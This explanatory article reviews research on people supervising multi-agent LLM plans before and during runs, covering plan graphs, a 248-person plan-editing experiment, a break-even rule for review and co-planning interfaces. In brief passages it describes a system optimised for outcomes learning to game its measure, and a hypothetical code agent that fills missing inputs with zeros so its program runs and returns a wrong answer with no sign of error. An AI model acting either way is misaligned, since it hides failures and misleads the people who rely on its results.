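# Human process-level supervision of multi-agent LLM plans: effort, control and risk trade-offs

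## What a multi-agent plan is and what there is to supervise

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from the text it receives. An LLM agent combines an LLM with tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The model picks an action, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action, repeating this until it has an answer. A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents with different tools or instructions. A person can supervise the system at the outcome level, by checking only its final output, or at the process level, by inspecting and changing the plan, the intermediate results or the stated reasoning before or during the run.

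In many of these systems one model, the planner (also called the orchestrator), splits the task into steps, assigns each step to an agent and revises the plan. *AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a description of the subtask, the agent assigned to it, the inputs it needs and the outputs it must deliver. In a plan graph, each node is a step and each arrow runs from an output of one step to an input of another. The arrows never form a loop, so every step has a definite place in the order of work.

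In plan-then-execute systems, the planner writes the entire plan first, and an agent runs only when it receives a step. Other systems plan one step at a time, or let agents divide the work by exchanging messages. They can adapt to events during the run, but as Kim and colleagues point out, step-by-step planning "lacks a global, inspectable plan structure". A person is left to inspect the transcript, which can get long. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, ran two agents in turns, with one issuing instructions and the other carrying them out. On a single question about Formula One points, the run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, accumulated over 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the run with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 750,000.

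The practical case for a central planner is that a plan graph for a comparable question fits on one screen, but so far this case rests on design reasoning. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) credit central planning with explicit data flow, less communication overhead and a more coherent plan, but they say they did not explore decentralised agents.

### One question and its plan

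He and colleagues studied how people edit plans in a prototype called AMBIPOM. One of their tasks asks how many kilometres separate the birthplaces of two basketball players, the winners of the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award (for the league's best substitute) in 1995 and in 2023. AMBIPOM has four agents, for search, code, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. An illustrative plan in its format could look like this:

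| Step | Agent | Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Find the winner of the award in the first year | award, year_1 = 1995 | player_1 |
| 2 | Search | Find the winner of the award in the second year | award, year_2 = 2023 | player_2 |
| 3 | Search | Find the first player's birthplace | player_1 | city_1 |
| 4 | Search | Find the second player's birthplace | player_2 | city_2 |
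| 5 | Search | Look up the coordinates of the first city | city_1 | lat_1, lon_1 |
| 6 | Search | Look up the coordinates of the second city | city_2 | lat_2, lon_2 |
| 7 | Code | Compute the distance over the earth's surface between the two points | lat_1, lon_1, lat_2, lon_2 | distance_km |

Steps 1, 3 and 5 form one chain and steps 2, 4 and 6 another, and the two meet at step 7. That step goes to the code agent because AMBIPOM's math agent handles only basic arithmetic, and calculating distance on a sphere requires sines and cosines. The plan names no player or city because the planner's instructions forbid it to add facts that the question does not contain. The agents have to find those facts when the plan runs. If every step succeeds, step 1 returns Anthony Mason, born in Miami, step 2 returns Malcolm Brogdon, born in Atlanta, and the final answer is about 975 km.

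If a user deletes step 6, step 7 still lists lat_2 and lon_2 among its inputs, but no remaining step produces them, and no step uses city_2. The result depends on which agent runs step 7. AMBIPOM instructs the math agent to return an empty value when it lacks the numbers for a calculation, and an empty answer is hard to overlook. The code agent has no such instruction. Its program needs four numbers, and it could easily get the program to run by setting the missing ones to zero. Latitude zero, longitude zero is a point in the sea off West Africa, some 9,000 km from Miami. All six remaining steps would finish, and the user would receive a wrong number in the right unit, with no sign of the error.

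This is an ordinary fault. He and colleagues also collected faulty plans that planner models had produced on their own. They found that the overall logic was usually sound and that the defects were mostly bad links and inputs that did not match outputs.

### Checking the answer and checking the route

Under outcome-level supervision, a person can recognize that the 9,000 km answer is wrong only if they already know something relevant, such as that both players were born in the United States. The graders in the AMBIPOM study had a reference distance and accepted anything within 10% of it, roughly 880 to 1,070 km, but a person with a real question has no such reference. Under process-level supervision, a person can catch the fault before anything runs by noticing that two inputs of step 7 have no source, which requires no knowledge of basketball.

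The same gap can also produce a correct answer. Suppose the name Atlanta reaches the code agent among the earlier results, and the model fills in the city's coordinates from its training data. The program returns 975 km, which passes an outcome check. Someone who reads the code would find coordinates that no search returned. They happened to be right for a large city, but they might be wrong for a small town. The 10% rule would also miss some errors, since any point within 90 km of Atlanta would pass.

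Gritta and colleagues observed a mild case of this. On the Formula One question, GPT-4.1 gave the right total, 46 points, but added up the drivers' scores without the code tool that the checklist required. The run scored 84 out of 100 for compliance with the prescribed steps. Such a score is less useful if the steps are unnecessary, and it is debatable whether adding five small numbers requires a code tool. Gritta and colleagues leave that open.

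A sound plan can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose all seven steps are in place, but step 1 returns Toni Kukoč. Winners of the award are listed by season, and a search for "1995" can easily land on the row for 1995–96, when Kukoč won. He was born in Split, Croatia, so the final figure is about 8,300 km. Reviewing the plan before the run would not reveal the error, because it is in an intermediate result. Even a supervisor who sees that result has to compare the name with the list of winners and notice the season to catch it.

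In the Formula One runs, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest compliance score, 97, but got the answer wrong because it made a reasoning error when picking out the drivers over 28 who had scored points. A supervisor who checks that a model followed the steps therefore still has to check its answer, and the reverse is also true.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers studied how to divide work between a person and an automated helper well before LLMs. Some wanted software to act for the user, while others wanted better tools for users to act with. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, so that the program offers a first attempt and the user can start it, stop it or refine the result. The test system, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked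 the user, or filled in a calendar entry for the user to correct.

LookOut uses expected utility to choose between acting and waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, *B* the benefit of acting when they do, and *C* the harm of acting when they don't. Acting is better than waiting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*). The required probability therefore rises with the harm a wrong guess would do. A person reviewing a plan graph faces a similar calculation in deciding whether the likely harm from an unreviewed plan outweighs the effort of reading it.

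The contrast between process and outcome took its present form at the research organisation Ought. In a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought argued for building AI systems from steps that people can understand, because no outcome is available to check for long-range forecasts or policy advice, and because a system optimised for good-looking outcomes may learn to game the measure.

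Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, applied the approach to questions about scientific papers. They split a task into steps and ran it on papers for which they had the answers. They then read the record of each failure to find the step at fault, repaired that step and ran the task again. One task was to tell whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The starting version was right 71% of the time, and in all 14 failures the step that selected a passage had missed the one that stated the placebo most clearly. They could not have identified that step from the error rate alone. After they redesigned the steps, accuracy rose to 98% on 48 trials, though a simple keyword search reached 94% on the same question.

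The supervisors in that work were developers who had the correct answers and were repairing a program for later use, whereas the user of a multi-agent system typically has one run to judge and no answer key. Reppert and colleagues also note that stated reasoning is certain to have contributed to an answer only if the model that gave the answer had no other information from which to reach it. The same limit applies to plan graphs. An arrow from step 6 to step 7 shows what the planner intended to pass along, but a code agent whose model can supply Atlanta's coordinates itself might ignore step 6's output.

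In model training, "process supervision" means using labels on individual reasoning steps to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the training of another model. Supervising a plan instead changes one run of a system without changing its models' weights.

### Where to step in, and at what price

Before the run, a person can read the plan graph and repair it, for example if step 7 lacks its inputs. During the run, results appear one step at a time, so the person can see Kukoč's name before any later step uses it. The interface that Kim and colleagues built lets the user overwrite an intermediate result and rerun the steps that depend on it. After the run, the person has the answer and the trace, which records each agent's steps, tool calls, results and stated reasons. Checking at this stage is early enough when the task is to find the distance between two cities, but too late if a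 step has already sent a message or paid a bill.

Each of these interventions has a price, and studies of plan editing measure it in terms of effort, control and risk.

Effort is the time and work that supervision requires of the person. He and colleagues recorded the time to finish a task and the number of operations (every request, edit or undo) and turns, where a turn is a round of changes that ends in running a step or the plan. They also used NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload. These measures can give different results, since one written request may replace ten edits but then take five minutes to check.

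Control is how closely the resulting change matches the one the user wanted. One measure is the user's own rating of the match on a seven-point scale. Another is plan stability, the share of steps outside the targeted part that a revision leaves unchanged. If a user selects step 7 of the faulty plan for repair and the planner also rewords steps 1 and 2, three of the five steps outside the target are unchanged, so stability is 0.6.

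Risk is the chance that an error gets through. In a nine-person pilot, Kim and colleagues measured it as false acceptance, the share of flawed plans that participants took to be correct. False acceptance is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. To assess revised plans, He and colleagues ran some of them and counted how many gave the right final answer. An unwanted rewrite always reduces the user's control, but it adds risk only when the altered steps no longer work and the user fails to notice.

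To restore step 6 by hand, the user has to write a task, choose an agent, name two outputs and draw three arrows, but then knows exactly what has changed. Asking the planner to restore it takes one sentence, but the user then has to reread the other steps for unrequested changes.

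## Deciding whether a person should review the plan before it runs

A person first has to decide whether to review the plan, and then whether to edit it by hand or request changes in writing. Review takes time even when the plan is sound, and a reviewer looking for faults may change something that worked. The value of review therefore depends on how often planners produce faulty plans, how often people repair them, and how often people spoil good ones. One large experiment measured what people do with both faulty and sound plans.

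### An experiment with 248 people

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an LLM agent as a daily assistant and varied how much they could intervene in its work. The system made a plan before executing it, but a single agent carried out each plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, and acted in a simulation, so its mistakes cost nobody any money.

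About half of the participants in the experiment could edit the plan before the run, and the rest had to use it unchanged. In each half, some let the agent run alone, while others approved or corrected every action as the agent proposed it. This made four groups of 60 to 64 crowdworkers, who earned £8.10 an hour plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

All participants worked through the same six tasks in random order. The plans were numbered steps with sub-steps, and editors could add, delete, reword or split a step. Participants learned in a tutorial that the agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action.

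Three of the six starting plans were faulty:

- In task 1, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into step 2, so the agent bought the euros and never made the sale. The remedy was to split the step.
- Task 2 was to pay off a credit card, and the request gave only the card's last five digits. The plan had no step to look up the full number.
- Task 3 was to book a television repair. The plan ended with a step to notify the user, for which the agent had no matching action, and in the researchers' sample run it filed the repair request a second time instead.

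The plans for tasks 4 to 6 were sound. They covered weekday alarms with a change on Thursdays, return flights to Amsterdam, and a week in Japan.

The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered all requirements with all necessary details. They counted a result as correct if the agent's actions matched a reference sequence, apart from harmless extras such as an additional search. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the run, to give a correct outcome. Their trust was "calibrated" when they trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted a lower one, and when they trusted a run with a correct result or distrusted one with an incorrect result.

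| Averages over tasks | No involvement | Supervised the run only | Edited the plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated trust in the result* | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

*Leaving out cases in which editing had lowered the plan's quality.

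On average, people who did both had the most correct results and people who only edited the plan had the fewest, but these differences were not statistically significant. The small drop in plan quality after editing was statistically significant. Effects also went in opposite directions on different tasks, which the averages don't show.

| Task | Plan quality as given | After editing (edited only / did both) | Correct: no involvement | Correct: run only | Correct: plan only | Correct: both |
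|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing the plan had a statistically significant effect on correct results on only two tasks. It helped on task 1, where 10 to 13% of people who edited the plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who had to accept it. It did harm on task 4, where success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent ran alone and from 89% to 82% when the person also supervised the run.

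The way people edited helps explain the harm on task 4. Across all tasks, they pressed delete 394 times, add 183 times and split 126 times. The agent took the details of each action from the sub-steps, so deleting a line that looked redundant could remove the hour or weekday that an alarm needed.

Involvement also raised people's workload scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Editing the plan affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising the run affected effort and people's rating of their own performance. The group that did both took longer, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the estimated 30. Involvement at either stage lowered people's confidence at that stage.

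### Findings about people and findings about an old model

A person who trusts every plan when half the plans are faulty gets a calibrated-trust score of 0.50, and participants came close to doing that. In the group with no involvement, on average 86% trusted the three faulty plans and 87% trusted the three sound ones, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was good. These shares follow from the scores for each task, since nobody in that group could alter a plan.

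He, Demartini and Gadiraju attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. All six plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

The measure scores trust against the plan's grade, but the researchers had asked about the outcome, and on two tasks the grade and the outcome didn't match. On task 2, 79% of the group with no involvement trusted the plan. The scoring counts them as wrong, although the unedited plan led to a correct result in 78% of that group's runs. On task 6, 81% trusted a plan graded 5, and the scoring counts them as right, although the agent then failed 94% of the time. Even judged by outcomes, trust was poorly calibrated, since people trusted the currency plan, which failed every time without an edit, about as readily as the alarm plan, which nearly always worked.

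Participants' self-rated expertise in LLMs and automatic assistants had almost no correlation with the quality of their plans, and those with more experience of assistants were slightly worse at judging results.

Other findings mainly concern GPT-3.5-turbo and the prototype. Of 717 plans graded 5, 235 still led to a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. On the Japan task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, which plan review could not have prevented. The fault in task 1 depends on the rule of one action per step, so an agent that can make two transactions in one step would not need the repair.

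The damage on task 4 happened because a person removed or garbled something in the plan and a weak agent failed to make up for it. A stronger agent might recover a missing alarm time from the user's original request. People's tendency to approve plausible plans and tamper with sound ones is more likely to carry over to newer systems than the exact success rates.

### A break-even rule

The figures for tasks 1 and 4 can be combined into a rule for deciding when review is worth it. The rule and the numbers below are illustrative; He, Demartini and Gadiraju did not calculate such a threshold.

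Let *p* be the chance that the plan is faulty, *r* the chance that review repairs a faulty plan, and *b* the chance that review spoils a sound one. Let *c* be the resources the review uses and *L* the loss if the task fails, both in the same unit, such as minutes or pounds. Suppose for simplicity that a faulty plan fails and a sound one succeeds.

Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the person pays *c* for certain, a faulty plan gets through unrepaired with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and a sound plan suffers damage with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The expected loss is then

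*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*bL*.

Review pays when this total is smaller than *pL*. Cancelling the common terms and dividing by *L* leaves *pr* > *c*/*L* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which means that the expected repairs must outweigh the cost plus the expected damage. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*b* + *c*/*L*) / (*r* + *b*).

When the agent ran alone, editing the plan raised success on task 1 from 0% to 10%, so *r* is about 0.10. It lowered success on task 4 from 95% to 75%, so *b* is about 0.20. Even if review took no time or effort, the threshold would be 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, meaning that about two plans in three would have to be faulty before review by these participants did more good than harm. When people also supervised the run, *r* was about 0.13 and *b* about 0.07, which lowers the threshold to 0.07 / 0.20, or 0.35. One likely reason is that a person who has damaged the plan gets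 another chance to notice the mistake when the agent proposes an odd action.

Tasks 1 and 4 are the ones with clear effects, so they may exaggerate both the repairs and the damage. The table therefore also includes the average changes in success across all three faulty plans and all three sound ones. The same formula applies if *r* and *b* stand for those averages. The last column assumes a two-minute review and a failure that takes an hour to fix.

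| Figures from | During the run | *r* | *b* | Threshold if review is free | Threshold at 2 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 4 | Agent alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Tasks 1 and 4 | Person supervises | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| All six tasks | Agent alone | −0.033 | 0.097 | Never pays | Never pays |
| All six tasks | Person supervises | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

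On average across all six tasks, editing the plan without supervising the run made results worse for both faulty and sound plans, so no fault rate would justify it. The thresholds are rough because the *r* of 0.10 is based on about six people, and a seven-point gap between groups of about 60 could be due to chance. With groups of this size, *b* in the supervised case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.19, which would put the threshold anywhere from 0 to about 0.6.

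If the review effort *c* exceeds *rL*, review is not worthwhile even when the plan is certain to be faulty. With an *r* of 0.10 and an hour at stake, review is never worthwhile if it takes more than six minutes.

The other consequence is that high stakes, which people often give as the reason for a review, are not enough to justify one. A larger *L* makes the reviewer's time matter less, but it does not change *b* / (*r* + *b*), the threshold for a free review. A reviewer who spoils more plans than they repair does more damage when more is at stake. High stakes justify looking for a better reviewer or a better way to review before adding more reviews.

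The calculation also gives every failure equal weight. If a plan spoiled by review only stops with an error, while a flawed plan left unrepaired sends money to the wrong account, then spoiling a plan should count for less than repairing one, and review is worthwhile in more cases.

### How often planners get it wrong

The AMBIPOM study provides estimates of *p*. He, Kim and colleagues had three models each write one plan for each of 200 benchmark questions, then inspected the plans. They separated faulty plans, which kept the expected format but had wrong or missing content, from plans that a program could not parse.

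| Planner | Faulty | Unparseable | Total of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 16 | 67 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 0 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5% |

The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is just under the 0.35 threshold for reviewers who also supervise the run, and half the 0.67 threshold for those who do not. The total also overstates how many faulty plans a person would have to find, because a program can reject the 16 unparseable ones. That leaves 51 faulty plans among 184, or 28%. GPT-5-mini's 2.5% is far below every positive threshold in the table. OpenAI released it in 2025 as a smaller version of GPT-5, so a stronger planner would probably produce even fewer faulty plans on the same questions.

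The remaining faults were mostly broken links and mismatched inputs, and finding some of them does not require a person either. A program can list every input that has no source, as in the plan from which someone had deleted step 6, without making a sound plan worse. But it cannot tell whether a correctly linked step looks up the wrong award.

When only 2.5% of plans are faulty, a reviewer must rarely spoil a sound one. Even if review costs nothing, it is worthwhile only when *b* is less than *r* × 0.025 / 0.975, or about one thirty-ninth of *r*. A reviewer who repairs eight faulty plans in ten may therefore spoil at most one sound plan in about 49. At GPT-4o-mini's fault rate of 14%, the same reviewer could spoil many more. If they spoil one sound plan in 50, review is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about 9% of the loss from a failure.

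### What a count of faults leaves out

These fault counts cover plans that are wrong in themselves. He, Kim and colleagues point out that a plan can also fail to match what the user meant, or miss a constraint from the user's field. For example, one question in their study is about the average tuition at the "top 5" universities on the East Coast. A plan can calculate the average correctly but use a ranking that the user would not have chosen.

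In the flight task from the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a flight to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night. The plan books both flights for tomorrow, as requested, and the researchers graded it 5. If the user had mixed up the dates, they could have caught the mistake by glancing at the plan before it ran. The agent also booked economy class, which the request did not mention.

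Participants in the experiment could not have caught such a slip, because they were supervising someone else's task and had no travel dates or seat preferences of their own. The design therefore omits what may be the strongest reason for review, that the user knows things that are not in the request. For a real user, *p* should include the chance that a plan is valid but unwanted. That chance will not necessarily shrink as planners improve, because a better planner still has no access to unstated preferences.

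Experts might also have a higher *r* and a lower *b*. The crowdworkers were using the interface for the first time, and some asked for an undo button and a way to drag steps into a new order. An undo button should lower *b* directly by letting people reverse edits they regret. General experience with AI made no difference to plan quality, so the experiment does not support counting it as expertise. Someone who knows how a currency trade works, or which inputs an agent needs, might do better, but the researchers did not measure that knowledge.

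Even if the reviewer notices a fault and asks the planner to fix it, the planner may leave it in place, as models often did with the naturally faulty plans in the AMBIPOM study.

### Asking before planning

A system can ask users for their unstated wishes instead of making them search a plan for what is missing. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches together in Microsoft Excel. They built a Plan Mode on top of a spreadsheet-editing agent and compared it with an Act Mode, in which the same agent starts work immediately. Both modes used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

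Plan Mode can read the workbook but cannot change it. If the request is ambiguous, the agent asks questions in the chat and then shows a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If the user skips a question, the model makes an assumption and writes it into the plan. The user can edit the steps, discuss them in the chat, or run the plan only up to a chosen step.

The 24 participants were regular spreadsheet users. Each did one task in each mode, either building a personal budget and a schedule or choosing a holiday and a film from large tables. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Only 10 participants changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly.

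| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements the user expressed | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Tokens the model generated | about 11,000 | about 17,000 |

People expressed nearly the same number of requirements in both modes, but the questions in Plan Mode led them to do so earlier. In Plan Mode, 37% of new requirements came in answer to a question, compared with 1% in Act Mode. The share that came after the agent had changed the workbook was 10% in Plan Mode and 35% in Act Mode.

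The finished workbooks had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 in Plan Mode and 23 of 24 in Act Mode). For tasks of this length, Plan Mode saved less than one turn of refinement and added more than a minute and a half. It would be more worthwhile if each refinement meant waiting an hour for a new run, but no task in the study was that long.

Even so, most participants preferred Plan Mode, particularly for building something new and for the longer tasks. Fourteen liked being able to edit or rearrange the plan, though many of them never did. Kumar and colleagues treat this sense of control as valuable in itself. It is a reason for caution when judging how well people supervised the plan, because the option to edit corrects errors only if people use it.

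The nine participants who had listed the most requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more. They had already given the agent much of the information the questions were meant to gather. Others liked to see a result and then change their minds, and one said that planning with the agent was no better than planning alone.

The study cannot show whether reviewing a plan prevents mistakes, because a personal budget has no single correct answer and the researchers compared which features the workbooks contained. They also gave a longer tutorial for Plan Mode, which may have influenced participants' opinions, and they work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature. They also worry that the agent may have steered which decisions users considered, since participants answered most of its questions and left most of the plans unchanged.

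### Four reasons to plan together

Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a more general system built around the same idea. It is an open-source interface to a team of agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Its planner asks a question if the task is unclear, then shows a list of steps that the user can edit or discuss. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan. The paper gives four reasons for this co-planning, all presented as hypotheses.

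One reason for a person to review the plan is that the request may be ambiguous. A plan shows how the system has understood the request, and a misunderstanding is easier to correct before a long run than after it. The Excel study supports correcting misunderstandings early. It also suggests that people do this mostly by answering the system's questions, since they answered nearly all of them and seldom changed the plan.

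Another factor is the user's prior knowledge. If a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, a sensible plan might start on Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. The request is clear, so the planner has no reason to ask, and only someone reading the plan would object. In a study with 12 users, Mozannar and colleagues found that people often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several complained that the system then did not incorporate their changes.

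A test with a simulated user gives a rough idea of how much a user's prior knowledge can help. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a model played a user who had a solution plan written by a person. The simulated user could also help during the run, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gain is not all due to planning.

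Another reason for review is that the user may be better at planning than the system. This reason was stronger when a planner got a third of its plans wrong, although the results from crowdworkers who worked with GPT-3.5-turbo did not support it. At a fault rate of 2.5%, it applies mainly to specialists working in their own field.

The last reason is that review can make oversight easier, because someone who has agreed to a plan knows what to expect and can watch the run less closely. This is the riskiest of the four reasons to rely on. On the Japan task, the plan was sound but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, so a person who paid less attention after approving the plan could have missed the error. Agreeing on a plan makes departures from it easier to recognise, but only if the person keeps watching the run.

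### Questions, review or neither

Answering a model's question is usually worth the time. The break-even rule also applies here, with *p* as the chance that the model's own guess would be wrong. Because the person knows the answer, *r* is close to 1, and because a considered answer does little damage, *b* is close to 0. The threshold is then roughly *c*/*L*. If an answer takes 20 seconds and a wrong guess takes 10 minutes to correct, answering saves time on average when the model would guess wrong more than once in 30 times. Many users in the Magentic-UI study wanted more questions when a task was underspecified, and two preferred to get several at once. Users who can predict the questions can avoid them by including the budget, dates and preferred sources in the request.

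Reviewing the plan makes sense when the user knows something that the planner does not and could recognise a step that conflicts with it. For example, a buyer who knows where an official charger is sold or a traveller with a fixed meeting date should read the plan. Review makes more sense if the run is long or its effects are hard to undo. Short plans also take little effort to read. The median plan in Magentic-UI had two steps on three of the four benchmarks its developers used.

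People often damaged sound plans, so a reviewer should change a step only if they can say what would go wrong without the change. A step that looks redundant should not be removed for that reason alone, because the agent may need it. Anyone who edits a plan should also supervise the run, since the group that edited without supervising had the worst results in the experiment.

Skipping both is reasonable when the request is complete, the planner is reliable on that kind of task, and a mistake is easy to see and undo. For example, He, Demartini and Gadiraju doubt that people want full control over setting an alarm, because supervising the agent can take longer than setting it by hand. The time is better spent checking the alarm afterwards.

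He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest a trial run in a simulation for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences but can't be found by reading the plan, such as the choice of itinerary in the Japan task. The agent completes the task without real effects, and the person reviews the plan and its results together before deciding what to change. One of their participants had asked for a similar cycle of planning, testing and planning again. A trial run requires a simulation that behaves like the real service, which is easier to provide for a spreadsheet than for a bank.

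## Four ways to change a plan

A reviewer who finds a fault in a plan can correct it by hand or describe the correction and have the planner make it. He et al. classify the possible changes along three axes. Mode is whether the user writes a request or edits the plan graph. Scope is whether the change may affect the whole plan or only a part the user has selected. Level is whether the change is a single edit, such as adding one arrow, or a compound one, such as merging three steps into one.

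Three two-way choices allow eight combinations, but AMBIPOM offers four main ways to change a plan. Scope matters only for written requests, because a graph edit affects only what the user edits, and level matters only for graph edits. The four ways are:

- Global feedback: a written request, after which the planner rewrites the whole plan.
- Targeted feedback: a written request, after which the planner rewrites only the steps the user selected.
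- Direct edit: a change the user makes to the graph by hand, which the system applies exactly as made.
- Assisted restructuring: a merge or split of selected steps that the user orders and the model works out.

### The update rule

He and colleagues define the revised plan separately for each of three cases:

| Change | Revised plan |
|---|---|
| Graph edit | *P′* = apply_ops(*P*₀, Δ) |
| Written request about the whole plan | *P′* = planner(*P*₀, Δ) |
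| Written request about a selected part | *P′* = planner(*S*₀, Δ) ⊕ (*P*₀ ∖ *S*₀) |

*P*₀ is the current plan and *P′* the revised one. Δ is the change, either the text of a request or a list of operations on the graph. *S*₀ is the selected part, *P*₀ ∖ *S*₀ is the rest of the plan, and ⊕ rejoins the two along the arrows that connected them. "planner" is a call to an LLM, so the same request can produce different plans. "apply_ops" is an ordinary program that carries out only the listed operations.

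After someone deletes step 6 from the birthplace plan, *P*₀ consists of steps 1 to 5 and step 7. If the user selects steps 4 and 7, those two make up *S*₀, and steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 make up *P*₀ ∖ *S*₀. The planner rewrites steps 4 and 7 and leaves the other four unchanged.

The rule does not depend on level. Assisted restructuring counts as a graph edit, but a model writes the list of operations, Δ = planner_op(selection), which the program then applies faithfully, *P′* = apply_ops(*P*₀, Δ). The user chooses only the steps and the type of operation, so the result needs checking like anything else the planner writes.

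### What the planner receives and what it may alter

For global feedback, the user types a request and presses Entire Replan. The planner receives the descriptions of the four agents, the rules for writing plans, the conversation so far, the whole plan and the request. It then writes the whole plan again. Its instructions are to fix the plan according to the feedback, with no requirement to leave the other steps unchanged. The user can add that requirement to the request, but no program enforces it.

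The wording of a request determines how much the planner has to guess. To test an earlier system, Kim and colleagues wrote each request in a detailed and a vague form. The detailed request for a new step names the agent and the steps before and after the new one, while the vague request names only the agent. For a missing arrow, the detailed request gives both ends, while the vague one is just for "a missing edge".

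To give targeted feedback, the user selects steps, types a request and presses Targeted Replan. The planner receives only the request, the selected steps and their boundary, which is the set of inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. The planner may add, remove, split or merge steps within this boundary. It gives the new steps negative numbers, which keeps them distinct from the steps outside.

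He and colleagues withhold the conversation and the rest of the plan because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format. The planner may therefore lack information about what the selected steps are for, so a targeted request has to include every fact it relies on. For example, "Use the ranking I mentioned earlier" can work as global feedback but not as targeted feedback, because the planner does not have the earlier conversation.

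A direct edit, such as the deletion of step 6, involves no model. The user can add or delete steps and arrows, reword a task, assign another agent, or change inputs, outputs and agent settings. The user can also merge steps into one that keeps their outside connections, or split one step into two that run in sequence. AMBIPOM applies each edit exactly as the user makes it, even if it harms the plan.

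In assisted restructuring, the user selects several steps and presses auto-merge, or selects one step and presses auto-split, without writing anything. The planner receives the selection, its boundary and a fixed instruction, either to merge the steps into exactly one or to split the step into a new arrangement. The rest of the prompt is the same as for targeted feedback. The model decides how many steps a split produces.

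Some selections of steps cannot be merged into one. If a user merged steps 2 and 6 but left out step 4, the merged step would need the city from step 4, and step 4 would need the player from the merged step. This loop would prevent either step from starting.

### The boundary rule

When the planner rewrites part of a plan, the new steps have to fit the old ones around them. AMBIPOM's instructions to the planner set three requirements:

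- Every variable that enters the selected part from outside must be an input of at least one new step.
- Every variable that leaves the selected part must be an output of at least one new step.
- The steps outside, and the arrows that cross the boundary, must stay exactly as they were.

In the complete birthplace plan, suppose the user selects step 6, which looks up the coordinates of the second city. The variable city_2 enters from step 4, and lat_2 and lon_2 leave for step 7. The planner might return any of these versions:

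| New version of step 6 | Inputs | Outputs | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the coordinates of city_2 in decimal degrees | city_2 | lat_2, lon_2 | Yes |
| Look up the coordinates of city_2 as a single pair | city_2 | coords_2 | No. Step 7 still needs lat_2 and lon_2, and no step produces them. |
| Look up the coordinates of the birthplace of player_2 | player_2 | lat_2, lon_2 | No. No step uses city_2, and player_2 needs a new arrow from step 2. |

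Returning a pair works only if step 7 accepts one, and the planner is not allowed to change step 7 because the user did not select it. A user who wants this change should select steps 6 and 7 together. The pair then stays inside the selection, and only city_2, lat_1 and lon_1 cross its boundary.

The rule is only an instruction, so a model can disobey it. In their benchmark of plan revisions, He and colleagues checked whether each revised part still fitted the plan around it and counted a mismatch as a failure.

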